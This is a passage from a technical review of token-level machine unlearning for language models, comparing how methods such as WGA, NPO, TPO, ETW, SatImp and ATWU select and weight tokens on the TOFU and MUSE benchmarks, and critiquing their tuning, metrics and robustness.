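The printed algorithm doesn't produce this window. It goes through the text from left to right, keeping a list of positions to penalise. At a selected token, it adds that position and the two on each side. At an unselected token, it removes the position if it is on the list. The loop therefore removes the two tokens after a selected one when it reaches them, unless they are selected too. The two tokens before the selected one stay because the loop has already passed them.

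If the score selected only "Wait" in the Montenegro answer, the printed algorithm would penalise "as a Wait" and spare the rest of the word, which defeats the purpose of the window. Wan and colleagues' preprint and their published version of November 2025 contain the same steps, and a code sketch in their overview diagram has the same problem if run in order. Selecting all the tokens before adding any neighbours fixes this. The code behind the results may well do so, but anyone who follows the printed version will penalise three tokens instead of five for an isolated target.

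The treatment of overlapping windows is also ambiguous. If the list keeps duplicates, a token near two selected tokens counts twice in the loss. The diagram shows each token's label as either on or off, which implies that each token counts only once.

A method could also avoid scoring tokens one at a time. For example, it could contrast gradients from the forget and retain data, then have the model generate whole spans, which shouldn't need a separate rule for filling gaps between marked tokens.

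### A mask against graded weights

A mask treats a token just below the cut-off as if it were "of". Graded weights avoid this sharp division but still penalise general tokens a little. Wu and Zhou tried both in TokenUnlearn, using the same importance scores $\phi_t$, which lie between 0 and 1. Their *hard selection* gives a weight of 1 to the highest-scoring fifth of an answer and 0 to the rest. Their *soft weighting* is

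$$w_t = \frac{e^{\phi_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

With this $\tau$, a token with a score of 1 gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of a token with a score of 0. This preference is fairly mild: if 4 tokens in a 20-token answer score 1 and the 16 general tokens score 0, the general tokens still get 35% of the total weight. Real scores are less sharply separated, so the general tokens' share would usually be larger.

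The table gives extraction strength for Llama 2 7B after unlearning TOFU's 10% split. Extraction strength should stay high for the retained authors and fall for the forgotten ones.

| Forget loss | Retained: all tokens | Retained: hard | Retained: soft | Forgotten: all tokens | Forgotten: hard | Forgotten: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
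| WGA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| RMU | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Hard selection beats soft weighting in 40 of 48 comparisons across four losses, three models and four measures, including all 12 comparisons for the retained authors. Soft weighting still beats uniform weights in 46 of 48, even though it penalises every token. Selection improves WGA least on this model, probably because WGA already reduces the penalty on tokens that the model has begun to forget.

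Graded weights should be safer when the scores are poor, because a target the scores miss still gets some penalty. These runs don't test that, since both versions used the same scores on the same short answers.

### Choosing the fraction to select

Hard selection needs a cut-off. When Wu and Zhou varied it with WGA as the forget loss, selecting 20% of the tokens worked better than selecting 10% or 60%. At 60%, extraction strength was about 0.63 on the retained authors and 0.13 on the forgotten ones. The model is given as Llama 2 in the text and Qwen 3 in a caption, but Llama 2 fits better, because uniform WGA scored 0.64 and 0.13 on it. By that comparison, sparing 40% of the tokens made almost no difference.

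TokenUnlearn applies the fraction to each answer separately. That suits the genre sentence, where two of the twelve words are targets. In a 200-token software licence with a six-token email address, it would select 40 tokens, at least 34 of them boilerplate. In a document with no private information, the mask would still select a fifth of the tokens.

The *weaker* forgetting under larger masks is also odd. The printed formula gives each target a weight of 1 whether the mask covers 20% or 60% of the answer, so penalising more of the words around it shouldn't protect it. The code may divide the loss by the number of selected tokens, which would give each target a third as much weight at 60% as at 20%. An optimizer such as Adam, which scales each update by the size of recent gradients, could have a similar effect, because more tokens would share a step of roughly fixed size. Under either explanation,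 a smaller mask both spares general tokens and pushes harder on each target, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

### Why the total size of the forget loss matters

Selection changes the balance between forgetting and retaining even if it selects the wrong words. Taken literally, the weights for an answer of 20 tokens add up to 20 under uniform unlearning, 4 under hard selection and 1 under soft weighting. Wu and Zhou kept the same multiplier on the retain loss throughout, so selection could make the retain loss much stronger relative to the forget loss. Adam wouldn't cancel this effect, because it rescales the combined gradient and leaves the balance between the two losses unchanged.

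Wu and Zhou say the change in gradient size is intentional because it amplifies the signal from each selected token. The printed mask doesn't amplify that signal, since each selected token keeps its weight of 1. Their remark would make sense if the code averages over the selected tokens, which would also explain the weaker forgetting at 60%.

Koh and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by rescaling ETW's weights to add up to the length of the answer, so ETW redistributes a fixed total among the tokens. In the genre sentence, the total is 12. If all of it were split equally between the two target words, each would have a weight of 6.

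Even with a fixed total weight, the size of the gradient can vary, because the push on each token is its weight times one minus the probability the model gives that token. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the model gives "Love" a probability of 0.6, "Inspired" 0.98 and each of the other ten words 0.99. The table shows the sum of the pushes at the start of unlearning.

| Weights | Total weight | Push on the two targets | Push on the other ten words |
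|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Mask, not rescaled | 2 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Mask, rescaled | 12 | 2.52 | 0 |

The unscaled mask removes five-sixths of the weight but only about a fifth of the total push, because gradient ascent initially pushes weakly on words the model is sure of. The rescaled mask has nearly five times the total push of uniform ascent. Because it rescales weights within each answer, an answer with no private facts gets the same average weight as one full of them.

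For a fair comparison, researchers therefore have to tune the strength of the forget loss separately for each method. Koh and colleagues did this, and these are the multipliers they chose for the 10% split:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Entity mask | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Noun mask | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ETW | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
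| TNPO | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| WGA | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| SatImp | 15 | 150 | 7 |
| NPO | 200 | 300 | 300 |

On the smallest model, the best multipliers range from 0.04 to 200, a factor of 5,000. SatImp needs a large multiplier because its weights start out tiny, below 0.05 at a confidence of 0.99 under either version of its formula. If every method used gradient ascent's multiplier of 0.10, SatImp would run at 1/150 of its tuned strength on this model. It would probably preserve utility very well, but only because it would unlearn almost nothing. ETW would run at nearly twice its best strength and might look needlessly destructive.

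The two masks needed smaller multipliers than uniform ascent, although they penalise fewer tokens. If the loss were a plain sum, one might expect them to need larger ones. Perhaps the code averages over the selected tokens here too, or the masks needed a gentler setting for some other reason. Either way, a printed formula doesn't reliably show how strong a penalty is in practice.

### Words that nobody penalised

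A token's probability can change even if its weight is 0. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect when Llama 2 7B unlearned TOFU's 5% split with NPO and no retain loss. Unlearning lasted ten epochs of six steps each.

Uniform NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When Zhou and colleagues restricted NPO to the words that ChatGPT had marked as unwanted, the model still lost 74% of its utility. They also measured the ordinary training loss on the unmarked words at each training step. This loss rose during the restricted run, so the model was forgetting those words too, even though the objective did not penalise them. The run had no retain loss to correct the damage.

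Their first remedy is a *preservation loss*, which trains the model on the unmarked words in the usual way. With $G$ for the set of those words in a forget answer, it is

$$\ell_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{t \in G} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If the forget loss is gradient ascent, adding this term is the same as giving the general tokens a weight of −1 instead of 0. In the genre sentence, training would lower the probability of "Love Inspired" and raise the probability of the other ten words.

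When Zhou and colleagues added the preservation loss to restricted NPO, the loss on unmarked words stayed low and utility fell much more slowly, while forget quality remained comparable. This is good evidence that damage to the unmarked words caused part of the lost utility, because the added term used no retained answers.

The preservation loss makes labelling mistakes more harmful, though. A target that the labeller misses gets no penalty under a mask, but the preservation loss trains the model on it again. DistilBERT would probably miss "Waiter" because it can predict the word from "/Waitress", and the preservation loss would then reinforce the mother's job while the forget loss is meant to remove the father's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate labels.

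Copyrighted prose has a similar problem even if the labels are right. Training on "had", "by" and "the" in the novel passage, with the original text before each word, reinforces part of the passage. For the longer texts in MUSE, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the preservation loss by a weight tuned between 0 and 0.01. Their general objective has no such weight. They don't explain why the range is so small, but it would make sense as a way to avoid teaching the model the text again.

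### Lowering a raw score instead of a probability

Utility still declined with the preservation loss, and Zhou and colleagues blame the way NPO lowers probabilities. The softmax function computes these probabilities from the model's raw score, or *logit*, $z_v$ for each candidate token $v$:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Each probability depends on all the logits, so a model can make "Waiter" less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other words. For the true token $y$ and any other token $k$, the slopes of the log-probability are

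$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1-p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = -p_k$$

A loss that lowers $\log p_y$ pushes the true token's logit down by $1-p_y$ and pushes each other token's logit up in proportion to its own probability. The upward pushes also add up to $1-p_y$.

Suppose only three words, each a single token, could follow "her mother worked as a". The table shows the push on each logit early in unlearning and later, before any NPO multiplier.

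| Word | Early probability | Early push | Later probability | Later push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Teacher | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.54 | +0.54 |
| Nurse | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.36 | +0.36 |

The update raises the probability of "Teacher" more than that of "Nurse" because "Teacher" was already more likely. The forget request doesn't concern teachers or nurses, but the update changes their relative probabilities, and this change can spread to other sentences through the shared parameters.

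The *logit preference loss* pushes directly on the target's logit alone. Let $\bar d$ be the average amount by which the logits of the $m$ marked tokens have fallen since unlearning began:

$$\ell_{\text{LPL}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta \bar d}\right), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i\right)$$

Here $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the logit of marked token $i$ before unlearning and $z_i$ is its current logit. NPO has the same form, but with the total fall in log-probability in place of $\bar d$.

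Differentiating the new loss gives a downward push on each marked logit of

$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta \bar d}}$$

and no direct push on any other logit. The second factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the logits fall, so the loss keeps NPO's brake. To reduce "Waiter" from 0.90 to 0.10 without moving the other logits, its own logit has to fall by $\log 81$, or about 4.4. "Teacher" and "Nurse" then end up at 0.54 and 0.36, still in their original ratio of three to two. UNDIAL's training target has the same shape, because it also subtracts from the true token's logit and leaves the others alone.

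With $\beta=0.32$, which Zhou and colleagues chose for Llama 2 on this split, the second factor is still 0.39 after a fall of 4.4 and drops to 0.08 after a fall of 10. All the marked tokens in an answer share this factor, so a very large drop in one token's logit could slow the forgetting of the others.

The new loss also has a substantial gradient on well-memorised tokens from the start. If an answer has four marked tokens, the gradient on each one's logit initially has a magnitude of 0.25, even if the model gives that token a probability of 0.99. With a loss based on the token's log-probability, the initial magnitude would be 0.01.

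A loss on logits has a weakness that a loss on probabilities avoids, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A model could therefore satisfy the logit loss by lowering every logit by 10, and "Waiter" would be as likely as before. The preservation loss wouldn't prevent this, because it depends only on probabilities. The good forgetting scores suggest that this didn't happen to any great extent.

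A real model also can't adjust one logit in isolation, since the same internal activations produce all of them. Lowering the logit of "Waiter" may lower those of similar words too. So the loss removes the direct upward push on other words, but their logits may still change.

### The two losses together

Zhou and colleagues call the combination of the logit and preservation losses *Targeted Preference Optimization*, or TPO. They compared each unlearned model's predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. NPO with the preservation loss changed the predictions a lot on both the forget and retain sets. TPO changed them less, as we would expect from the softmax argument.

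These results are for the 5% split. A forget quality above 0.05 passes TOFU's test. Before unlearning, utility was 0.76 for Llama 2 7B and 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | 7B: forget quality | 7B: utility | 3B: forget quality | 3B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, all words | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| NPO, marked words | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| NPO, all words + retain loss | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
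| NPO, marked words + retain loss | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| TPO + retain loss | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Without a retain loss, TPO preserves far more utility than either version of NPO on both models. On the larger model, it preserves more than NPO does with a retain loss. Adding a retain loss to TPO raises utility only from 0.67 to 0.70 on that model, so the general words in the forget answers seem to preserve much of the utility that a retain set would. That would help a company that no longer has its original training data. On the harder 10% split, TPO still keeps about 70% of the original utility and has the highest forget quality of the methods tested.

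Tuning gave TPO some advantage. Zhou and colleagues searched for TPO's best $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.5 for each model and split, but left NPO's at 0.1. A better $\beta$ might have helped NPO, although the gap was large. They also added the preservation loss before replacing NPO with the logit loss, so these runs don't show how well the logit loss would work alone.

TOFU also suits training on unmarked words because its forgotten and retained answers are short biographical sentences in the same style. Training on "The author's full name is" in a forgotten answer therefore helps with the retained ones. In the software licence, training on the unmarked text would preserve little beyond the licence itself, so the company would still need a retain set for everything the document doesn't contain.

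## Whether better token selection gives better unlearning

Papers on token selection often report that their score finds the target words more accurately than other scores, and that their method unlearns better. More accurate selection may explain the better unlearning, but the cause could also be the method's forget loss, its tuning or the way the paper measures forgetting.

### How well the scores find labelled words

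Koh et al. and Yüce et al. both calculated AUROCs on TOFU's 10% split, but with different oracle labels. Koh et al. used the hand labels that Yang et al. made, while Yüce et al. used the ChatGPT labels of Zhou et al. In the Montenegro answer, the hand labels include "mother" and "father" as well as the two jobs, whereas the ChatGPT prompt excludes both words.

Koh and colleagues also tried a third, automatic set of labels. They prompted a model trained on TOFU to restate each answer as one short phrase and used the words in that phrase as the targets.

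| Score | Hand labels | Automatic labels | ChatGPT labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation (WGA) | about 34 | 46 | 33 |
| Importance (Imp) | 66 | 54 | 67–68 |
| Entropy (ETW) | 72 or more | 58 | 67–68 |
| Noun mask | – | 62 | 67–68 |
| SeUL and Selective Unlearning masks | – | – | 54–63 |
| Learned scorer (ATWU) | – | – | 75 |

Entropy leads every other score by at least six points on the hand labels, but it has no clear lead over importance or the noun mask on the ChatGPT labels. This difference may come partly from the labels themselves and partly from how the tokens are compared. Yüce and colleagues rank tokens within each answer, while Koh and colleagues plot one curve for the whole split, which presumably pools the tokens of all answers. ETW's rescaling can't change the order of tokens within one answer, but it makes weights from different answers easier to compare, so pooling could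 favour ETW.

The low score for saturation and the fairly high one for importance are the same finding. WGA's weight rises with confidence and Imp's falls, so they rank the tokens in opposite orders and their AUROCs must add up to 100. WGA therefore scores about 34 on the hand labels, though Koh and colleagues say only that it does no better than guessing.

The noun mask's AUROC of 62% on the automatic labels is calculated from two published figures and is not itself published. The mask selected 58.4% of the target tokens and 33.7% of the general ones. With ties counted as half, a mask's AUROC is (1 + the difference between those shares) / 2, which gives 62%. Koh and colleagues write that entropy remains the best score on these labels, but by this calculation the noun mask beats it.

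The AUROCs are closer to 50 on the automatic labels, probably because those labels are poor. For one answer, the model produced "Acknowledge and appreciate individually", although the answer says "individuals". The hand labels also needed repair because their file stores the words without spaces. Koh and colleagues wrote a script to find the words in the text and corrected some of its mistakes by hand. In an answer about Montenegro's parents, where the file lists the words out of order, the script picked out the fragments "ther" and "the". Random labelling errors pull every AUROC towards 50, so the true differences between scores may be larger than those in the table.

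### Oracle labels with two different losses

Yüce and colleagues tested different combinations of labels and losses on the one-billion-parameter model and TOFU's 10% split to separate the effects of the two. The table gives judge-based scores. The bounded loss is the one that builds saturation into gradient ascent, and WGA serves as its version without token selection.

| Token weights | Forget loss | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Unlearning quality |
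|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Gradient ascent | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Uniform | Bounded (WGA) | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Oracle labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| Oracle labels | Bounded | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| Learned scores | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| Learned scores | Bounded | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| Learned scores | Bounded, score also in exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

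Gradient ascent reaches 39.5 even with perfect labels, slightly below the 41.5 that saturation reaches without labels. Yüce and colleagues conclude that good token scores can't make up for a brittle loss, and the experiment supports this.

The bounded loss and the oracle labels seem about equally important here, and each helps much more when combined with the other. Compared with uniform gradient ascent, the labels alone add 14.7 points and the loss alone adds 16.7. Together they add 61.4, almost twice the sum of the separate gains. With the bounded loss, adding oracle labels more than doubles unlearning quality by improving both forgetting and retention.

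The two-point gap between 39.5 and 41.5 is too small to show whether labels or saturation works better. The split has 400 forget questions, so the sampling error on a score near 50 is about 2.5 points, before counting variation between training runs.

Yüce and colleagues say saturation helps by preventing over-forgetting of general tokens. That may be true for WGA, but it can't be the main reason saturation helps the oracle labels, because the oracle mask never penalises general tokens directly. Saturation more likely helps there by changing how each update is divided among the target tokens. Gradient ascent produces the largest gradients on tokens the model has already forgotten, and Yüce and colleagues cap the size of each update, so a few forgotten tokens could take up most of an update before the others are forgotten. Saturation removes the forgotten tokens from the update, which leaves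 more of it for the facts the model still knows.

The oracle labels also suit this test unusually well, because ChatGPT chose the words that answer each TOFU question and the judge grades answers to rewordings of the same question. The 86.2 is therefore close to an upper limit for hiding answers to known questions. The same mask could do much worse at removing every trace of a person's name, which might require different labels.

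The learned scores compare less well with other methods than the 78.1 suggests. With the same bounded loss as the oracle labels, they reach 58.5, a gain of 17 points against the labels' 45. SatImp, which needs only the model's confidence, reaches 60.7. The other 19.6 points of the 78.1 come from putting the score in the exponent, which changes the loss as well as the selection. A constant score of one half there would halve every token's exponent and so strengthen forgetting without selecting anything. Yüce and colleagues don't report a run with a constant or with entropy in the exponent, so some of the gain may not depend on learned scores.

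### Eight token-weighted methods compared

The widest comparison of token-weighted methods uses the same model and split. The extraction-strength gap is the score on the retained authors minus the score on the forgotten ones, so higher is better. The methods in the last two rows don't choose tokens.

| Method | Tokens chosen by | Extraction-strength gap | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Unlearning quality |
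|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeUL | low probability | 0.574 | 42.6 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
| Selective Unlearning | two neural assistants | 0.514 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| Selective Unlearning | two n-gram assistants | 0.559 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| FUNDIAL | noun mask | 0.712 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 35.4 |
| ETW | entropy | 0.572 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| WGA | saturation only | 0.696 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| SatImp | saturation and importance | 0.704 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
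| ATWU | learned scorer | 0.717 | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | – | 0.550 | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| NPO | – | 0.627 | 56.0 | 1.4 | 54.6 |

These methods differ little in their effect on general ability. Accuracy on MMLU stays between 44.8% and 45.5%, compared with 45.1% for the original model, and a judge rates every model's everyday replies at least as good as the original's.

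SeUL, ETW and both versions of Selective Unlearning use plain gradient ascent as their loss, so they can be compared with the gradient ascent rows of the previous table. Every selection method beats uniform ascent, but a higher AUROC doesn't bring a higher score. The n-gram assistants have an AUROC of at most 63 and reach a score of 39.7, while perfect labels reach 39.5. The learned scorer has an AUROC of 75 but reaches only 27.2, no more than the neural assistants. With this loss, better selection seems to stop helping early.

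NPO beats six of the eight token-weighted methods, although it gives all the tokens in an answer the same weight. Only SatImp and ATWU do better, and both combine token scores with saturation. (JensUn, another method without token selection, scores 82.8 and would top the table, but the judge preferred its everyday replies to the original model's only 23.5% of the time.)

None of the rows uses a random mask, the control that would show how much of any improvement comes simply from penalising fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues did compare a random mask with masks of the tokens the model was least and most confident about, selecting the same share of each answer. They report that masks can improve on uniform ascent but do worse than graded weights, and they don't discuss the random mask separately.

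Wu and Zhou found the opposite, that masks usually did better than graded weights. The two results may be compatible because the studies used different graded weights. The ones that did best for Yang and colleagues were saturation weights, which shrink as a token is forgotten. Wu and Zhou based theirs on importance scores, which don't shrink in this way.

Yang and colleagues also found that weights can help without identifying any targets. When they averaged saturation weights over groups of tokens, whole answers or whole batches, forgetting was generally much worse than with separate weights for each token. Part of the benefit of working at token level may therefore come from stopping the unlearning of each token in time, whether or not the method identifies which tokens matter.

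### Entropy weighting in its authors' tests and in others'

Koh and colleagues found that ETW beat NPO on both forgetting and model utility, but Yüce and colleagues later scored it 15 points below NPO on the same benchmark split and model size.

Of the two teams, only Koh and colleagues judge success by comparing the model with a retrained one. But this difference doesn't explain why NPO moves ahead of ETW, because in their runs NPO left the answer words more probable than ETW did.

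Tuning is a better candidate. Koh and colleagues ran ETW at a temperature of 1.5, which evens out the weights, whereas Yüce and colleagues chose 0.16 through a search. If the model splits its probability 0.99 to 0.01 between two words at one position and 0.6 to 0.4 at another, the second position gets about 12 times the weight of the first at a temperature of 1. At 0.16, the first gets practically no weight. The same formula therefore penalises quite different sets of tokens at the two teams' settings.

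NPO's settings differ even more. Koh and colleagues multiplied its forget loss by 200 relative to the retain loss, and Yüce and colleagues by about 0.03. They also set NPO's parameter $\beta$ to different values, 0.5 and 0.1, which changes how soon the loss's gradient fades during unlearning and may explain much of the difference in multipliers.

ETW's results on hazardous knowledge are also mixed. In the WMDP test by Koh and colleagues, ETW lowered accuracy to 36.5% on the biology questions and 29.8% on the cybersecurity questions. The simple entity mask, one of the weakest methods on TOFU, matched ETW on biology and lowered cybersecurity accuracy further, to 28.6%.

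### Tuning, repeated runs and who runs the test

Yüce and colleagues tuned their methods more thoroughly than most. For each method, they ran 50 trials on the small TOFU model, starting from the settings that the method's authors recommend, and then searched again for a learning rate on the larger model. They credit tuning for RMU's strong result, since RMU had done poorly in an earlier comparison.

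According to Yüce and colleagues, a badly chosen layer alone can change RMU's result significantly. They searched for the best layer and ended up with layer 4, the lowest in their search range. Wu and Zhou applied RMU at layers 14 to 16 of their larger models, where it preserved the retained answers worse than any other baseline. Adding token selection improved it, but a different layer might have done as much. This is only a suspicion because the models differ, but a selective method can easily look good next to a poorly tuned baseline.

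The result of even a thorough search over settings depends on the metric it optimises. One round of judge-based evaluation costs about $180, so Yüce and colleagues chose their TOFU settings by the extraction-strength gap and used the judge only at the end. Among the best methods, the gap is a poor predictor of unlearning quality. WGA and SatImp differ by only 0.008 on the gap but by 19.2 points in unlearning quality.

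This also casts doubt on the figure of 41.5 for saturation without selection. The tuned SatImp has an exponent of 1.43 on confidence and only 0.17 on its importance term. The importance term is therefore 0.46 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.89 at a confidence of 0.5, so it favours uncertain tokens by a factor of only two. This makes SatImp mostly saturation, and its confidence exponent is smaller than the 2.14 chosen for WGA, which makes forgetting stronger. The WGA search could also have picked 1.43. If the search had used the judge's scores, saturation alone might have scored well above 41.5, and the advantage of oracle labels would look smaller.

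The published settings cover ETW, WGA, SatImp and ATWU, but not SeUL, Selective Unlearning, FUNDIAL or the runs with oracle labels, so it's hard to tell whether the lower half of the comparison did worse because the methods are weak or because their settings were poorly chosen.

Each final result is also a single run, so gaps of a few points mean little. Revising the ATWU code was enough to change its score from 66.6 to 78.1. *OFMU* (2025), which proposes a method without token selection, reports averages over three random seeds with their spread. Three seeds per method is a small sample, but it would at least show whether the order of ETW, the n-gram assistants and WGA is stable.

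The evidence also comes mostly from small models. Yüce and colleagues tested the oracle labels only on the one-billion-parameter model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, WGA rises to 62.1 and SatImp to 75.6, while uniform ascent stays at 22.4. Better selection may therefore add less on larger models once the loss includes saturation, but this is a guess without oracle labels at that size.

Most of these papers introduce a method and report that it beats the others. The table of eight methods is more useful than most because seven of them were tested by people who hadn't developed them. SatImp does fairly well in it, and ETW does less well. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) is another outside test of methods including SatImp, WGA and UNDIAL, on models that also process images. In one of its settings, SatImp's scores on the forget and retain questions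 changed by no more than two points when the questions were paraphrased. It's unclear how far results on image questions apply to text.

### Whether the fact has gone or only its wording

A model may stop reciting an answer and still know the fact. Extraction strength can't tell these apart because it counts exact matches only. For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $k$ be the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes the rest perfectly, always choosing its most likely token. Then

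$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

A model that recites the whole answer from the question alone scores 1. If a model gives Carmen Montenegro's parents' jobs word for word except for a lowercase "o" in "optometrist", its completion matches only once the prompt includes "Opt". The score then falls nearly to zero, although the answer reveals both jobs. Yüce and colleagues therefore warn that a low score doesn't prove forgetting.

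FUNDIAL and ATWU have almost the same extraction-strength gap (0.712 and 0.717), but FUNDIAL's unlearning quality is 35.4 and ATWU's is 78.1. Nearly all of that difference is in forgetting. FUNDIAL trains the model towards its original predictions with the probability of each noun or name reduced. This may change the wording of an answer but leave the model able to state the fact when the question is asked differently.

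The same problem affects earlier evidence for token selection. Yang and colleagues used extraction strength to compare hand labels with saturation, and half of the 48 improvements that Wu and Zhou found with masks on TOFU were in extraction strength. Those gains could be real, but extraction strength measures exact wording, so they are weak evidence that a model has lost the facts.

The judge-based test is harder to pass because it rewords each question and counts the most revealing answer. On the one-billion-parameter model, the score falls from the original 93.1 to 47.8 with ETW, 41.0 with NPO, 32.9 with SatImp and 14.5 with ATWU. Rewording a question can therefore still draw out some answers even after unlearning with ATWU, the best token-weighted method. On the larger model, ATWU lowers the score to only 4.8.

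Koh and colleagues also used a *membership inference* measure, which estimates whether an outsider could tell that the forget documents had been in the training data. A score of zero means that the model looks like the retrained one, and −100 means roughly that nothing has changed. On the 10% split and the smallest model, ETW scored −9.6, WGA −3.1 and NPO −39.2. Averaged over the three splits, ignoring the sign, ETW's score was closest to zero on the two smaller models and about level with SatImp's on Llama 2. The judge's score doesn't capture this advantage of entropy weighting, since hiding the answer is a different aim from hiding that the model ever saw it.

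### Harder questions, mixed prompts and retraining

Other tests of recovery mostly cover methods that act on whole answers. *TULIP* (2026) found that the TOFU forget quality of NPO and SimNPO dropped sharply on reworded questions. In *OFMU*, both methods also weakened when a question required two or three steps of reasoning or was in another language. A token-selective method could have the same weakness because it also trains on one wording of each fact.

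Narrow changes to a model may also be fragile. *TULIP*'s method changes the model along a single direction, and it lost some of its robustness when the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits. They suspect that such a localised change doesn't survive coarse rounding. A token mask restricts which tokens enter the loss, not which parameters change, so it may not have the same problem, but a more selective update won't necessarily last longer.

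In *SEPS*, Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) put a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt, in both orders. They score a method by subtracting the average quality of the forget answers from that of the retain answers, with a floor at zero, so 1 means perfect separation. On TOFU's 10% split, ten whole-answer methods scored between 0.0002 and 0.149. A method that trains towards maximum entropy did very well on separate questions, with 0.97 for forgetting and 0.70 for utility, but its separation score on mixed prompts was 0.04. With this kind of method, a single forget question in the prompt also ruined the answer to the retain question.

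Token selection should help here if it works as intended. A model that has lost only the link between Carmen Montenegro's father and his job should still be able to answer a second question about somebody else. The judge-based test doesn't check this, because it places material about retained authors before a forget question but grades only the forget answer.

Retraining is a stronger test, because it can bring back knowledge that no prompt reveals. *RepSelect* (2026) studied the removal of harmful tendencies as well as facts. For the tendencies, the other methods it tested looked about as selective as RepSelect before retraining, but they had almost no resistance to retraining. Good results straight after unlearning are therefore weak evidence that the effect will last. Wu and Zhou, Koh and colleagues, and Yüce and colleagues don't report retraining their unlearned models on related text.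 The examples in the judge's prompts concern only retained authors, so the model can't relearn anything about the forgotten authors from them.

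## Long documents and knowledge spread over many words

Most of the comparisons so far used TOFU, whose short answers suit token selection unusually well. The question makes clear which fact matters, most of the other words in the answer repeat the question, and the fact itself usually takes up a few neighbouring words. The model is then tested on the same fact.

A novel or a technical article has no accompanying question. To unlearn a passage from a novel, a model must forget the order of ordinary words. In a field such as virology, the dangerous knowledge is spread over many sentences and uses the same vocabulary as harmless science.

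### Interrupting a recitation

A mask on the novel passage might penalise only "key" and "house". Suppose someone prompts the unlearned model with the passage up to "by the time", and it continues "she found the letter, and nobody was left in the room to ask what it opened". Only two of these sixteen words differ from the book. MUSE scores verbatim recall with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The other fourteen words form that series, so the score is 87.5 out of 100, and the publisher could fairly complain that the model still recites the book.

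The model might instead stop reproducing the book after "letter", because the text before each later word no longer matches the original. But the forget loss doesn't train it to do this. The loss scores each word given the true text before it, and the mask leaves out "and nobody was left", so the model isn't trained to forget those words after "found the key". A user who types in the missing word may therefore get the next passage of the book.

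When SeUL penalised a small part of each document, the model also forgot many of the words that the mask had spared. This spillover is harmful if the spared text is a software licence, but the publisher of a novel would want it. SeUL's results therefore suggest that a mask could work on copyrighted prose because forgetting spreads beyond the penalised words.

### Labelling a whole novel

Long documents are also harder to label. In the Harry Potter half of MUSE, each forget sample has about 175,000 words, or more than 200,000 tokens. ChatGPT-4o, the labeller that had worked best on TOFU, could take in only 128,000 tokens, so Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT's guessing test instead. Human annotators in the SeUL study marked 50 short documents, roughly 10,000 tokens in all, so marking one Harry Potter sample would be about twenty times as much work.

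The length limit is probably the easier problem to solve, because a company could split a book into chapters or use a model that accepts longer inputs. The ChatGPT prompt would still need a question, which a chapter of a novel doesn't provide.

### Labelled words on MUSE

Without a retain set, Zhou and colleagues' full method, TPO, preserved most of the model's utility on TOFU but not on MUSE. On MUSE's news articles, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TPO all reduced knowledge of the retained articles to zero without retain training. On the books, the model's score for retained knowledge fell from 69.4 to 1.2 even with SimNPO, the best of the four.

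Zhou and colleagues blame the size of the forget set. Another likely reason is that the preservation loss, which protected the model's utility on TOFU, had almost no weight on these longer texts.

The results were much better with retain training. The table gives MUSE scores out of 100. Recall measures how well the model recites the forget text, and the two knowledge columns measure how well it answers questions about the forget and retain texts. Privacy measures membership inference, and zero is the best score.

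| Text and method | Forget: recall | Forget: knowledge | Privacy | Retain: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | −99.8 | 54.6 |
| News, retrained | 19.8 | 31.7 | 0 | 55.3 |
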